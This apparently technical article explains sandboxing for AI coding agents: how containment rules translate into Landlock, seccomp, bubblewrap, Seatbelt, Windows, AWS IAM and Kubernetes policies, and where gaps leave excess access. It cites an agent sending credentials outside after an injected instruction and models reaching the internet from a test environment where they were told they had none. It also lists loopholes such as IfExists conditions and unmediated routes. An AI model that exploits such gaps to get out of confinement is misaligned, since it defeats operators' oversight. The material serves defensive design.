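# When a sandbox for AI agents cannot express its containment policy: detecting the gap and choosing a response

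## From a containment specification to an enforced policy

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only some of its computer's files, network addresses and other resources. Operators use sandboxes to confine AI agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly picks actions and software tools carry them out. The containment specification is the operator's decision about what the agent may read, write and contact. The operator then has to restate it in a policy language, the notation in which an operating system or cloud service accepts access rules. A rule in the specification that cannot be written in the available policy language is an expressiveness gap, and a policy written despite the gap can allow more than it appears to.

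### Why operators confine agents

Many of the commands an agent runs have no human author. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which describes a Linux sandbox for coding agents, lists several kinds of code that run without human review: shell commands the model proposes, scripts the agent downloads, build steps and third-party plugins. Any of these could delete files by accident, read the developer's login keys or connect to an attacker's server. A single task may start dozens of such commands a minute, too many for a person to check. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code that users who repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they approve, which it calls "approval fatigue".

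Written instructions to the model do not enforce the rules that the sandbox cannot express. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) treat the model as an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted party whose requests a lower layer must check. They point out that security advice in a prompt steers the model's output, but text that arrives later can override it. The trade publication InfoQ (2026) reported a controlled test in which Claude Code followed, in 24 of 25 attempts, a plausible but illegitimate instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside destination.

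Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and safeguards have made failures less likely. Each new permission increases the damage a failure could do, and a sandbox limits that damage.

### An example specification

Suppose a coding agent works on a repository, the folder that holds a software project. The operator's specification has four rules:

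- The secrets rule: the agent may read every file in the repository except those whose names end in .env, which by convention hold passwords and keys.
- The workspace rule: the agent may write only inside its workspace, one directory reserved for its output.
- The documentation rule: the agent may send GET requests, the web's ordinary request for fetching a page, to one documentation host, and may contact nothing else.
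- The test rule: once tests begin, the agent may not use the network at all.

The operator translates these rules into one or more policy languages, and an enforcement point applies the result by allowing or blocking actions while the agent runs. Enforcement points include the kernel (the core of the operating system), network proxies and cloud authorization services, and one specification often needs several of them. A kernel can check a file path, for instance, but a proxy has to parse the web request to find the word GET.

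The workspace rule is a static rule, one the operator can settle before the program starts, because the permitted directory is already known. The documentation rule and the test rule are runtime rules because they depend on values that exist only when the program acts. Wang and Zheng discuss a case similar to the test rule, in which installing packages requires network access but the tests that follow should not keep it. The sandbox can observe when the test program starts, but Wang and Zheng call the change "not expressible as a single static ruleset". The secrets rule poses a different problem because it is a carve-out, an exception within a wider grant, and some languages can grant access to a directory but cannot exclude a file inside it.

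### Intended actions and allowed actions

Let I be the set of actions that the specification allows, and E the set that the enforced policy allows. A perfect translation has E = I. Excess access is E \ I, the actions that the enforced policy allows but the specification forbids. Lost access is I \ E, the actions that the specification allows but the enforced policy blocks. The same policy can have both excess and lost access.

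An invented example shows how the two trade off. The repository has 200 files, 3 of them secret, so the set I contains 197 file reads. Two of the secrets are in the config directory with 10 ordinary files, and the third is in the deploy directory with 27 ordinary files. The policy language can only open or close whole directories and cannot make exceptions for files inside them.

| Policy | Readable files | Excess access | Lost access |
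|---|---|---|---|
| Open the whole repository | 200 | 3 | 0 |
| Close config | 188 | 1 | 10 |
| Close config and deploy | 160 | 0 | 37 |
| Refuse to start the agent | 0 | 0 | 197 |

Closing both directories is a narrower substitute, meaning an enforceable rule with E ⊆ I. It has no excess access but some lost access. Whether that is acceptable to the operator depends on the task, since an agent told to repair a script in deploy will fail. The counts can also mislead. A policy that exposed all 3 secrets and blocked 3 ordinary files would leave 197 files readable, exactly the intended number, and would still be wrong. The counts also treat all files as equally important, although one leaked key may do more harm than 37 unreadable files.

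When no narrower substitute will work, the sandbox can fail closed, meaning it blocks the action or refuses to start when it cannot enforce a rule. Alternatively, it can run the agent with some of the specified restrictions missing, which is called degraded confinement. Opening the whole repository because the policy language cannot express exceptions is degraded confinement, whether or not anyone tells the operator.

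Under the test rule, the members of I and E have to be actions at a given point in a run, because the same GET request to the same host belongs to I before the tests and falls outside it afterwards. Suppose a run makes 12 documentation requests before the tests and attempts 5 after them. If the policy language cannot distinguish phases, leaving the network on gives an excess of 5, and turning it off blocks the 12 requests that belong to I.

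*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitor for agents from Google DeepMind, describes an agent that uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and issues the same upload command again. A correct monitor has to allow the first upload and block the second, which no fixed list of permitted commands can do because the two commands are identical.

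### Three failures that look alike

If an agent reads a .env file that the operator meant to put off limits, the policy language may have had no way to state that exception. In that case, rewording the policy will not help, and the operator has to find another language, add another enforcement point or accept a narrower substitute.

The operator may also have written too broad a grant even though the policy language can express the exception, for example by excluding .env files in the top directory and forgetting those in subdirectories. Correcting the rule fixes this. Someone can find the mistake by comparing the policy with the specification, without running the agent.

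A policy can also be correct but not enforced. The rule may never have taken effect, or the action may have taken a route that the enforcement point does not cover. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's per-command sandbox restricts only shell commands; built-in tools, external tool servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) need a wider boundary around the whole process. Pirch and colleagues make the general point that a sandbox is effective only if it mediates all relevant effects. Finding this kind of failure requires testing the running system, because the text of the policy is correct.

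Public accounts do not always separate these causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which the company's models reached the internet from a third party's test environment after being told that they had no internet access. It attributes the access to a misconfiguration, which could mean that a rule was written too broadly or that a correct rule never took effect. An expressiveness gap is unlikely, since "no internet" is among the easiest network rules to state. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the environment's configuration, and now asks testers to verify it before every evaluation.

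### What a monitor can enforce

A gap in one policy language may disappear in a richer one, but other limits hold for every language enforced by watching a program run. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the standard account of these limits. It considers mechanisms that observe the steps of a running program, called the target, and halt it when the next step would violate the policy. Firewalls and most operating-system controls belong to this class. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far, not about what the target will do later or might have done in other runs.

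Three conditions on an enforceable policy follow. Write P(σ) for "the policy accepts the run σ".

1. The policy judges each run by itself. A set of runs satisfies the policy exactly when P(σ) holds for every run σ in the set.
2. Later steps cannot repair a violation. If P rejects a finite run τ, it also rejects every run that begins with τ. The target might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope of a good end.
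3. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If P rejects σ, it rejects some finite initial part of σ.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. Informally, it forbids some "bad thing" from happening during any run, and in each forbidden run the bad thing has happened by a definite point. Schneider showed that no execution monitor can enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

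A monitor cannot enforce every safety property, because it must also be able to prevent the violation. For example, "nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. If the limit counts the target's execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the target.

Access control meets Schneider's condition, so the secrets, workspace and documentation rules do too, and so does the test rule. Schneider gives the example of a policy that forbids sending messages after a file read, which a machine with two states can check. The test rule also needs only two states. The machine starts in "before tests" and moves to "tests begun" when the test program starts. The second state has no transition for a network operation, so the monitor halts the target if it attempts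 one. If an operator cannot state the test rule, the obstacle is therefore the particular policy language, not Schneider's theorem. Schneider also noted that operating-system abstractions are coarse, so policies often have to be approximations.

The two-state machine enforces its rule only if its labels are complete and the target cannot alter the monitor's record of its state. The definition of "send" has to include every way to send a message, and there may be many, some of them obscure.

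Schneider's analysis also explains why narrower substitutes work. Forbidding additional runs never violates a safety property, so a monitor that enforces a narrower policy also enforces the original one. However, it may also forbid acceptable runs, and in the extreme case it forbids all of them, as in the last row of the table.

Information flow shows why one might accept a monitor that blocks some harmless runs. Take the rule "nothing the agent sends may depend on the contents of a secret file". Checking it requires knowing what the agent would have sent had the secret been different, and a single run cannot show that. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule. If a command reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them, even when the written text had nothing to do with the file it read. Sistla and colleagues report that, of 74 harmless runs that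 the monitor blocked, 17 involved reads of secret or sensitive files, typically by search commands that open every file whether or not anyone uses the contents.

Recent work on agents accepts Schneider's boundary. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a monitor for packaged agent skills, takes safety properties as the monitor's theoretical limit, and Sistla and colleagues do the same for Tether. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends the theorem to account for the policy language. A gate that decides before each irreversible action can enforce exactly those safety policies that its own language can represent, provided that it gets correct answers to the factual questions on which the policy depends. (Ray excludes the empty policy, which accepts no run.) A monitor that can delay actions can enforce more policies than a gate that must allow or block each action immediately. For example,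 it could enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives.

### Rules about intent and meaning

Ray's proviso about correct answers excludes much of what operators want. For example, "The agent must not act against the user's interests" is a rule about intent. An agent can take the same steps in the same order whether it is honestly pursuing the task or serving an attacker. The monitor receives the same input in both cases and has to return the same verdict, so no language that describes only observable steps can distinguish them.

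Rules about the meaning of content are slightly different, because the text can be inspected but there is no exact test for what it means. Ray describes an assistant that sends email and makes payments. A gate can check exactly whether a transfer exceeds a daily cap, or whether the assistant is sending something after the user has revoked access. But "Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" depends on recognizing personal data, which requires a classifier that will sometimes be wrong. In one of Ray's experiments, a gate built on a small language model cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

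Code has the same problem. A harmful edit to a file that the agent is allowed to edit breaks no rule about files or networks. Among recorded runs that fell outside Tether's model of actions, Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on another required inspecting content in a way that no formal monitor can. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most existing systems verify the safety of single actions, and that no current system reliably bridges the gap between this and the safety of the whole task at scale.

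An operator can often replace a rule about the agent's intent with a rule about what it can access. A sandbox policy cannot exactly express "do not misuse the credentials", but it can express "the credentials stay outside the sandbox". Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that credentials which never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker. This rule is a narrower substitute, and it also blocks every legitimate use the agent would have made of those credentials.

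## What operating-system policy languages can and cannot say

Sandboxes for coding agents mostly rely on the operating system's existing access controls: Landlock, seccomp-bpf and namespaces (through the tool bubblewrap) on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, and restricted tokens with access lists on Windows. None of the five can express the documentation rule, one of the four rules in the example specification. They differ in which of the other three they can express, so a sandbox can often cover a gap in one mechanism with another.

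### Landlock

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a program without administrator rights restrict itself and every program it later starts. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the feature's documentation for Linux 7.2, describes two types of rule. A filesystem rule names a directory or file and lists the actions it permits there, such as reading or writing. A network rule names a port, the number that identifies a service on a machine, and permits connecting to that port or listening on it.

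A program collects its Landlock rules in a ruleset, which first declares the actions it handles. Landlock blocks every handled action that no rule permits, but it does not restrict unhandled actions. The exception is moving a file to another directory, which Landlock blocks unless a rule permits it. A ruleset that handles writing but not connecting therefore does not limit network connections. Once a ruleset is in force, the program cannot remove it and can only add further rulesets, called layers, up to a limit of 16.

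In Landlock, a grant on a directory covers everything beneath it. A layer permits access to a file if any of its rules along the file's path allows it, so a rule on a file inside a readable directory can add rights but not remove them. Landlock therefore cannot express the secrets rule as an exception to a directory grant.

Adding layers does not let a policy permit reading a directory while excluding something beneath it. Let T(d) be the directory d and everything beneath it. Each layer permits reading in a union of such trees, and every layer must permit a read, so the enforced policy is the intersection of the layers. Two trees T(a) and T(b) are either nested or separate, so their intersection is the smaller tree or nothing. The intersection of the layers is therefore also a union of whole trees, so it cannot contain d without containing everything beneath d.

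The October 2026 edition of Salaün's *Landlock*, which covers newer kernels, describes the same design. Since Linux 7.2, a program can add a rule with an empty list of permitted actions. Such a rule only suppresses log messages about blocked attempts, although it looks like a denial.

An operator can get the effect of a carve-out by listing the permitted files instead. In the example repository, suppose the 160 files outside config and deploy are in separate directories. A launcher, the program that sets up the sandbox, can grant access to each of those directories and add 37 rules for the ordinary files in config and deploy. These rules match the specification exactly at the start, but they can stop matching it as the agent works. If the agent creates an ordinary file in config, no rule covers it, so the agent cannot read it back (lost access). If a build step writes a new .env file into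 one of the granted directories, the agent can read it (excess access). Salaün recommends granting rights as far down the directory tree as possible, for example to a documents folder and a temporary folder instead of the whole home directory. For the secrets rule, the equivalent is to keep the .env files outside the repository.

Landlock checks read and write permissions when a program opens a file, not at each later read or write. Files already open when the ruleset takes effect stay accessible, so the launcher has to close any that the agent should not have. Many containers use OverlayFS, which merges several directory trees into one. A Landlock rule on one of the underlying trees does not restrict the merged view.

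Landlock cannot control some file actions. Salaün lists changes to a file's permissions, owner, timestamps and extended attributes among them. Under the workspace rule, Landlock can stop the agent from changing the contents of a file outside the workspace, but not from changing that file's permissions. Whether this counts as excess access depends on what the operator meant by "write".

#### Network rules

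Landlock's network rules have no field for a host. The documentation rule needs port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, but a Landlock rule that opens port 443 opens it on every machine the agent can reach. Sending all traffic through a filtering proxy on a local port has the same problem, because the rule that permits the proxy's port also permits that port on every other machine. Jarkko Sakkinen, a Linux kernel developer, tried to reproduce the policy of Anthropic's sandbox in a tool called Landstrip. Landlock rules covered the whole file policy and, with help from seccomp, all of the network policy except allow and deny lists for domains.

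In Linux 7.0, Landlock's network rules covered only TCP, the protocol behind most web connections, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page. Papers from early 2026 may describe this limit, but Linux 7.2 added rules for UDP, which carries most name lookups and some web traffic. Like the TCP rules, the UDP rules apply to ports, not hosts. Neither set covers other protocols, including SCTP and Multipath TCP, so a ruleset that closes every TCP and UDP port does not block all network access.

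#### Interface versions

Landlock adds controls in numbered versions of its interface. The releases up to 7.2 in this table come from the Linux man-pages' *Landlock* (2026).

| Interface version | Linux release | What a ruleset can newly control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | 5.19 | Moving and linking files between directories |
| 3 | 6.2 | Truncating files (cutting their contents short) |
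| 4 | 6.7 | TCP, by port |
| 5 | 6.10 | Device-specific commands |
| 6 | 6.12 | Signals and abstract Unix sockets that reach outside the sandbox |
| 7 | 6.15 | Logging of blocked actions |
| 8 | 7.0 | All threads of a running program at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | Unix sockets that have a file path |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP, by port |
| 11 | 7.3 | A ban on gaining privileges, tied to successful enforcement |
| 12 | 7.4 (expected) | Linux capabilities and namespaces |

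Linux 7.3 came out on 18 October 2026, according to Vaughan-Nichols's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (2026). The kernel release given for version 12 is an inference, because the October documentation describes that version's rules but Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (2026) does not list them among the changes for 7.3. Torvalds announced the second test release of Linux 7.4 on 8 November in *Linux 7.4-rc2* (2026).

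The rules Landlock can enforce depend on its interface version. Before version 3, it could not block truncation, so an agent forbidden to write outside its workspace could still empty files outside it. The man-pages recommend querying the kernel for this version instead of relying on the release number, because vendors sometimes add newer features to older kernels.

Upgrading the kernel does not tighten an existing sandbox. A ruleset written for version 4 does not cover UDP, so UDP stays open on Linux 7.2 until someone revises the ruleset. Salaün explains that this is deliberate because a sandbox that became stricter after a system update could break applications. The categories added in version 12 work differently. Once a ruleset handles capabilities, for example, any capability a future kernel introduces stays blocked until a rule permits it.

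### Seccomp-bpf

Seccomp-bpf filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, for example to open a file, start a process or send data. A policy is a small program, called a filter, which the kernel runs at the start of every system call. The filter receives the number of the call, the processor architecture, the address of the calling instruction and six raw arguments. It returns an action for the kernel to take, such as allowing the call, making it fail with an error, or killing the process.

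On a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine, a program that opens config/.env for reading usually makes system call number 257, openat. The filter can check whether the request is for reading or writing because one argument holds those flags as a number. It cannot check the file name. A name does not fit into a 64-bit argument, so the program passes a pointer, the address in its own memory where the name is stored, and the filter has no instruction for reading that memory. The same address could hold "README" in one call and "config/.env" in the next.

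The kernel developers left this instruction out because another thread of the same program could change the name after the filter checked it and before the kernel used it. The filter would then approve one file and the kernel would open another. Landlock avoids this problem by checking after the kernel has resolved the name to a particular file. Sakkinen considers such timing gaps more serious with agents and says "races cannot exist," because agents' speed of reaction worries him more than their intelligence.

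Because a filter cannot read file names, it cannot express the secrets rule or the workspace rule. It can only block all opening of files for writing or allow all of it. Even that requires reading the flags, which openat2, a newer version of the call, also passes through a pointer, so a filter that depends on the flags has to reject openat2 entirely. The filter cannot express the documentation rule either, because a program that connects to a server passes the server's address and port through a pointer.

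A filter can, however, block the creation of internet sockets, because the program passes the socket type as a plain number. This covers the protocols that Landlock's TCP and UDP rules miss. A filter can also block the calls that change file permissions, which Landlock leaves open, but it can't limit the block to certain directories. A build script that marks its own output as executable would therefore fail even inside the workspace.

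A filter keeps no record of earlier calls, so it cannot detect that the tests have begun. The launcher can install a second, stricter filter at that moment. The kernel then runs both and applies the more restrictive result. Like a Landlock layer, the new filter is permanent, and any program started afterwards inherits it. It does not close connections that are already open, so the launcher has to close them.

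### Bubblewrap

Bubblewrap, which Claude Code uses on Linux, is a command-line tool that starts a program inside a restricted view of the system. It builds this view with Linux namespaces, which give a group of processes their own version of a resource such as the directory tree or the network interfaces. Bubblewrap's basic rule is a mount, which places a directory or file from the host at a path in the new tree, either read-only or writable. Anything the operator does not mount has no path inside the sandbox.

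Bubblewrap can enforce the workspace rule with one writable mount among read-only ones. The kernel refuses every change to files on a read-only mount, including changes of owner and permissions, so bubblewrap also covers this gap in Landlock. A read-only mount does not stop the agent from connecting to Unix sockets inside it, which are file-like endpoints that programs on one machine use to exchange data. Landlock has been able to restrict those connections since version 9.

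Bubblewrap can also make exceptions, because a later mount hides what is beneath it. For the secrets rule, a launcher mounts the repository and then mounts an empty file over each of the 3 secret files. It has to find them first, since a mount applies to a path, not a pattern such as "names ending in .env". Unlike the Landlock file list, this approach lets the agent read every ordinary file it creates in config, but it also lets the agent read any .env file that appears there after the sandbox starts.

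A sandbox either shares the host's network or gets a new one on which it can reach only itself. The agent cannot switch between them during a run, so enforcing the test rule means restarting it in a sandbox without a network. Salaün writes that namespaces "are not designed for access-control" and notes that they lack fine-grained restrictions. He also warns that their complexity can cause security problems when untrusted programs can manipulate them. A process needs no special privilege to create a user namespace, and it holds every administrator capability inside the one it creates. According to the patch series *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, which proposed the namespace rules in the last row of the version table, those rules are the only way to restrict the creation of user namespaces.

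Sakkinen recommends running a fine-grained sandbox inside a coarse one. The inner sandbox, built with something like Landstrip, protects individual files in the user's home directory. The outer one, a container with a disposable system directory, limits damage to the rest of the machine.

### Seatbelt

Seatbelt is the common name for the sandbox in the macOS kernel, which Claude Code uses on Apple computers. A Seatbelt rule consists of a verdict, an operation and usually a condition on the object. The condition can be an exact path, everything beneath a directory, or a regular expression (a text pattern). If several rules match, the last one decides. The secrets rule therefore takes two lines:

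```
(allow file-read* (subpath "/work/repo"))
(deny file-read* (regex #"^/work/repo/.*\.env$"))
```

The kernel compares the pattern with the path each time a program tries to open a file, so the rule also covers .env files that appear during the run. Seatbelt is the only one of the five mechanisms that can express the secrets rule as the operator wrote it. The workspace rule works the same way, first denying all writes and then allowing them in one directory.

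Seatbelt's network conditions are much weaker. They can specify a port, but the host must be either the local machine or any machine. Seatbelt can therefore confine an agent to a proxy on a local port, which Landlock's port rules cannot do, but it cannot specify a documentation host. A profile takes effect when the program starts, and child processes inherit it. A process under one profile generally cannot apply another, so the test rule again requires a restart.

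Apple has deprecated sandbox-exec, the command that applies custom profiles, and publishes no reference for the profile language. Most public knowledge of the language comes from the profiles Apple ships and from outside researchers. An operator can test a profile on one version of macOS, but Apple publishes no guarantee that it will behave the same way on the next.

### Windows restricted tokens and access lists

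Windows stores access rules with the objects they protect. Each file has an access list whose entries allow or deny certain actions to an identity, such as a user or group. Each process has an access token that lists its identities and privileges. When a process opens a file, Windows checks the entries in order until it has granted everything the process requested or an entry denies part of the request. As with Landlock, later reads and writes use the result of that first check.

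A launcher can give the agent a restricted token, which has fewer privileges and a second list of identities. Windows then checks access against each list and allows an action only if both checks pass. In a variant called a write-restricted token, the second check applies only to writes. To enforce the workspace rule, the launcher creates a new identity, adds it to the second list and grants it write access to the workspace. The agent can still read what the user can read, but its writes fail wherever the access list does not include the new identity. The second list often contains broad identities such as Everyone, because many programs do not start without them. Any folder that Everyone can write to then remains writable, and the operator has to find such folders separately.

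Access lists support carve-outs because an entry can deny access to one file in a readable directory. They cannot match files by name pattern, so the launcher has to add a denial to each .env file, for an identity that the agent has and the user's other programs do not. A .env file created later normally inherits its directory's entries, which let the agent read it. Entries set directly on a file take precedence over inherited ones, so a denial inherited from the config directory does not override a permission set on a file inside it. The entries are stored on disk and remain after the run unless the launcher removes them.

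Internet connections have no access list. Both network rules need a separate enforcement point, such as the Windows firewall.

### The four rules compared

In the table below, "stated with help" means that the mechanism makes every decision, but a launcher has to prepare a list or act at the right moment. "Not statable" means that another enforcement point has to make the decision.

| Mechanism | Secrets rule | Workspace rule | Documentation rule | Test rule |
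|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Stated with help: launcher lists the permitted files | Stated: write access to one directory, though permission changes elsewhere stay possible | Not statable: rules name ports, not hosts or GET | Stated with help: launcher adds a layer that closes TCP and UDP |
| Seccomp-bpf | Not statable: file name is behind a pointer | Not statable: file name is behind a pointer | Not statable: server address is behind a pointer | Stated with help: launcher adds a filter against new internet sockets |
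| Bubblewrap | Stated with help: launcher covers each secret file | Stated: one writable mount | Not statable: network is all or nothing | Stated with help: launcher restarts the agent without a network |
| Seatbelt | Stated: a denial with a name pattern | Stated: write access to one directory | Not statable: the only host it can name is the local machine | Stated with help: launcher restarts the agent under a stricter profile |
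| Windows tokens and lists | Stated with help: launcher adds a denial to each secret file | Stated with help: launcher adds a new identity to the workspace's list | Not statable: no access lists for internet connections | Not statable: no access lists for internet connections |

### Recurring causes

Many of the gaps arise because the controls are too coarse. Landlock controls whole ports, seccomp-bpf whole types of system call, and bubblewrap the whole network. New kernel releases can add finer controls, as Linux 7.2 did for UDP, but network addresses would still not be enough to express the documentation rule. A program normally looks up a host's name before asking the kernel to connect to a numeric address, and one address may serve many unrelated sites.

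A separate problem is that a policy language can have fine-grained rules but no way to make exceptions to broader ones. Landlock can grant access to a single file but cannot exclude one from a wider grant. It can also block all signals to processes outside the sandbox, but it cannot then allow signals to just one of those processes.

None of the five languages lets a rule depend on earlier events. Schneider's two-state machine for the test rule has to store only one fact, and a launcher can imitate it by adding a Landlock layer or a seccomp filter when the tests begin. This works because the test rule never restores the network. To restore it after the tests, the launcher would have to start a new process, since neither Landlock nor seccomp lets a program undo a restriction.

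The remaining cause is that some rules depend on runtime values that the mechanism cannot read. For example, seccomp-bpf cannot read file names, and none of the five mechanisms can read the word GET in an HTTP request. A finer kernel rule would not usually help with GET, because on an encrypted connection the program encrypts its request before passing it to the kernel. In that case, only a component that takes part in the encryption, such as a proxy that the agent's programs trust, can tell a GET request from any other.

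## What cloud policy languages can say, and grants that came out too wide

Agents also act outside the machine they run on. They call cloud services with credentials, run in containers on a shared cluster and use tools that a company hosts elsewhere. IAM policies at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Kubernetes NetworkPolicy and Cedar cover much of this activity. IAM and Cedar can express the carve-outs that Landlock cannot, and Cedar can express the whole documentation rule. However, each of the three languages applies only to requests that reach its enforcement point.

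### AWS IAM

Identity and Access Management (IAM) is the authorization service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. It decides every request to an AWS service, such as a request to read a file in S3, the AWS file store. An IAM policy is a list of statements. Each statement has an effect, Allow or Deny, and describes the requests it covers with up to four elements:

- The principal is the user, role or service that makes the request. A role is an identity that a program can take on temporarily.
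- The action is the operation, such as s3:GetObject, which reads a stored file.
- The resource is the object the request acts on, such as one file or every file in a bucket (a top-level S3 folder).
- The condition, which is optional, tests other facts about the request, such as its time or the sender's network address.

IAM denies a request by default, unless it comes from the account's root user. Let A₁, …, Aₘ be the Allow statements in a policy and D₁, …, Dₙ the Deny statements. The policy allows a request r exactly when

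(A₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Aₘ(r)) ∧ ¬(D₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Dₙ(r)).

AWS IAM allows a request only if at least one Allow matches and no Deny does. In an example from AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account*, a user tries to save a file to a bucket for logs. IAM checks for a Deny first, finds one and refuses the request.

Because Deny statements subtract from a grant, IAM can express carve-outs. If the example repository were in an S3 bucket, these statements would express the secrets rule:

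```
{ "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-repo/*" },
{ "Effect": "Deny",  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-repo/*.env" }
```

The asterisk matches any run of characters, and IAM compares the pattern with the file name at each request, so the denial, like the Seatbelt rule, also covers .env files that appear later.

#### Several policies at once

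More than one policy usually applies to a request. Identity-based policies, attached to a user or role, and resource-based policies, attached to an object such as a bucket, can grant access. Other types only set an upper limit on access. They include organization-wide control policies, permissions boundaries on a user or role, and session policies, which a program can supply when it asks for temporary credentials. According to AWS (2025), IAM searches all of these for a Deny before it checks whether the grants and limits allow the request.

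A session policy lets an agent's launcher take a broad role and request credentials that cover only the current task. But if a bucket's own policy grants access directly to the agent's session, IAM allows the request even when the session policy does not include it. An operator who needs a firm limit has to write an explicit Deny.

Requests between accounts follow other rules. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, describe a role called Ace in one account that requests a file from a bucket in another:

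| Bucket's policy | Ace's policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Allows Ace's account | None | Deny |
| None | Allows reading the bucket | Deny |
| Allows Ace's account | Allows reading the bucket | Allow |

In the last row, the bucket's policy does not name Ace. It gives permission to Ace's account, which passes it on through Ace's own policy. A reviewer who evaluated the bucket's policy for Ace alone would wrongly conclude that Ace has no access. An operator therefore has to evaluate the policies together to find the set E of allowed actions. AWS's documentation of this evaluation missed two edge cases, which Barnett and colleagues found by comparing it with the running service on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests. AWS has since corrected the documentation.

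### Conditions that match when a value is missing

A condition tests context keys, named values that accompany a request. The key aws:SourceIp, for example, holds the address the request came from. Not every request carries every key, and a condition on an absent key still produces a result. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* and AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys* give the results for each type of operator:

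| Operator | Result if the key is absent | Effect of an Allow | Effect of a Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| StringEquals, IpAddress, Bool | No match | Grants nothing | Blocks nothing |
| StringNotEquals, NotIpAddress | Match | Grants access | Blocks access |
| Operators ending in IfExists | Match | Grants access | Blocks access |
| ForAllValues:StringEquals | Match | Grants access | Blocks access |
| ForAnyValue:StringEquals | No match | Grants nothing | Blocks nothing |

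A policy can grant too much access when a request lacks the key, either because an Allow still matches or because a Deny does not. Both statements can look restrictive to a reader who assumes the key is always present.

#### IfExists

Suppose the agent holds AWS credentials, and the operator wants them to work only from the sandbox's network (203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255). The operator can write an Allow with an IpAddress condition on aws:SourceIp, but requests that travel through a VPC endpoint, a private connection between a customer's network and AWS, do not carry aws:SourceIp. If the sandbox uses such an endpoint, IAM blocks the agent's legitimate requests.

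Changing the operator to IpAddressIfExists makes those requests work, but the statement then also matches requests that arrive through any other VPC endpoint. AWS gives a similar condition that tests an address range and a private network, each with IfExists, and notes that the condition is true when both keys are absent. A safer policy has two Allow statements, one that requires the address range and one that requires the sandbox's own private network, with neither using IfExists.

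IfExists has legitimate uses. In an AWS example, a policy should let a user start only certain types of virtual machine. Starting a machine also involves disk images, login keys and other resources that have no machine type, so a plain condition on the type blocks every start. With IfExists, IAM tests the type only for resources that have one.

#### ForAllValues

Some keys hold several values, such as the names of all the tags in a request. ForAllValues checks that every value is on the policy's list. If a request has no values for the key, the condition is true because no value is off the list.

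The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives an example of a storage bucket policy that appears to let only one role write files. The policy allows anyone to write on the condition, expressed with ForAllValues, that the requester's identity is that role. An anonymous requester has no identity key, so the condition holds and the public can write to the bucket.

AWS advises against using ForAllValues with single-valued keys such as the identity key. For keys that can hold several values, it recommends adding a Null condition that requires the key to be present. One of its examples lets users delete only the tags "environment" and "cost-center" from a virtual machine. The Null condition prevents a request that lists no tags from matching.

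#### Missing keys in a Deny

A Deny can also fail to apply. One AWS example policy denies copying stored files when the key aws:SecureTransport is false, meaning the connection is unencrypted. If the key is missing, the condition does not match and the statement blocks nothing. A negated operator is often safer for a Deny, because "deny unless the value is X", written with StringNotEquals, also denies requests that have no value.

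These traps are all overly broad grants rather than expressiveness gaps, because IAM can test whether a key is present. To find them, a reviewer has to know which keys each type of request carries.

### Kubernetes NetworkPolicy

Kubernetes runs containers on a group of machines, called a cluster. Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers that share a network address. A NetworkPolicy selects pods by their labels and lists the connections those pods may make or receive. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a rule can identify the other end of a connection as a set of pods, a namespace (a named division of the cluster) or a block of IP addresses, and can also specify ports.

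A pod that no policy selects can connect to anything. Once a policy for outgoing traffic selects it, the pod can make only the connections that some policy lists. The following policy comes as close to the documentation rule as the language allows, assuming that the documentation host has the address 198.51.100.7:

```
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: { app: agent }
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
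  - to:
    - ipBlock: { cidr: 198.51.100.7/32 }
    ports:
    - { protocol: TCP, port: 443 }
```

This is narrower than the Landlock rule, which opens port 443 on every machine, but it still differs from the specification. The agent can send POST as well as GET requests, and it can reach any other site that shares the address. If the host's address changes, the agent loses access until someone edits the policy. The policy also blocks the name lookups the agent needs to find the host, so the operator has to add a rule for the cluster's name server. Kubernetes also allows traffic between a pod and the machine it runs on, whatever addresses the policy lists.

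The language has no field for a web path or a request method because its enforcement point works on network packets. minikube's *Network Policy* describes the rules as applying at "the IP address or port level". The path and the method, such as GET, are inside the encrypted content, which the enforcement point cannot read.

A connection is allowed if any policy that selects the pod lists it. A policy can exclude addresses from a block it allows, but unlike a Deny in IAM, the exclusion doesn't override other policies. If one policy allows a range except for one address and another policy for the same pod allows that address, the pod can reach it. Whoever adds the second policy may not know that the first one exists.

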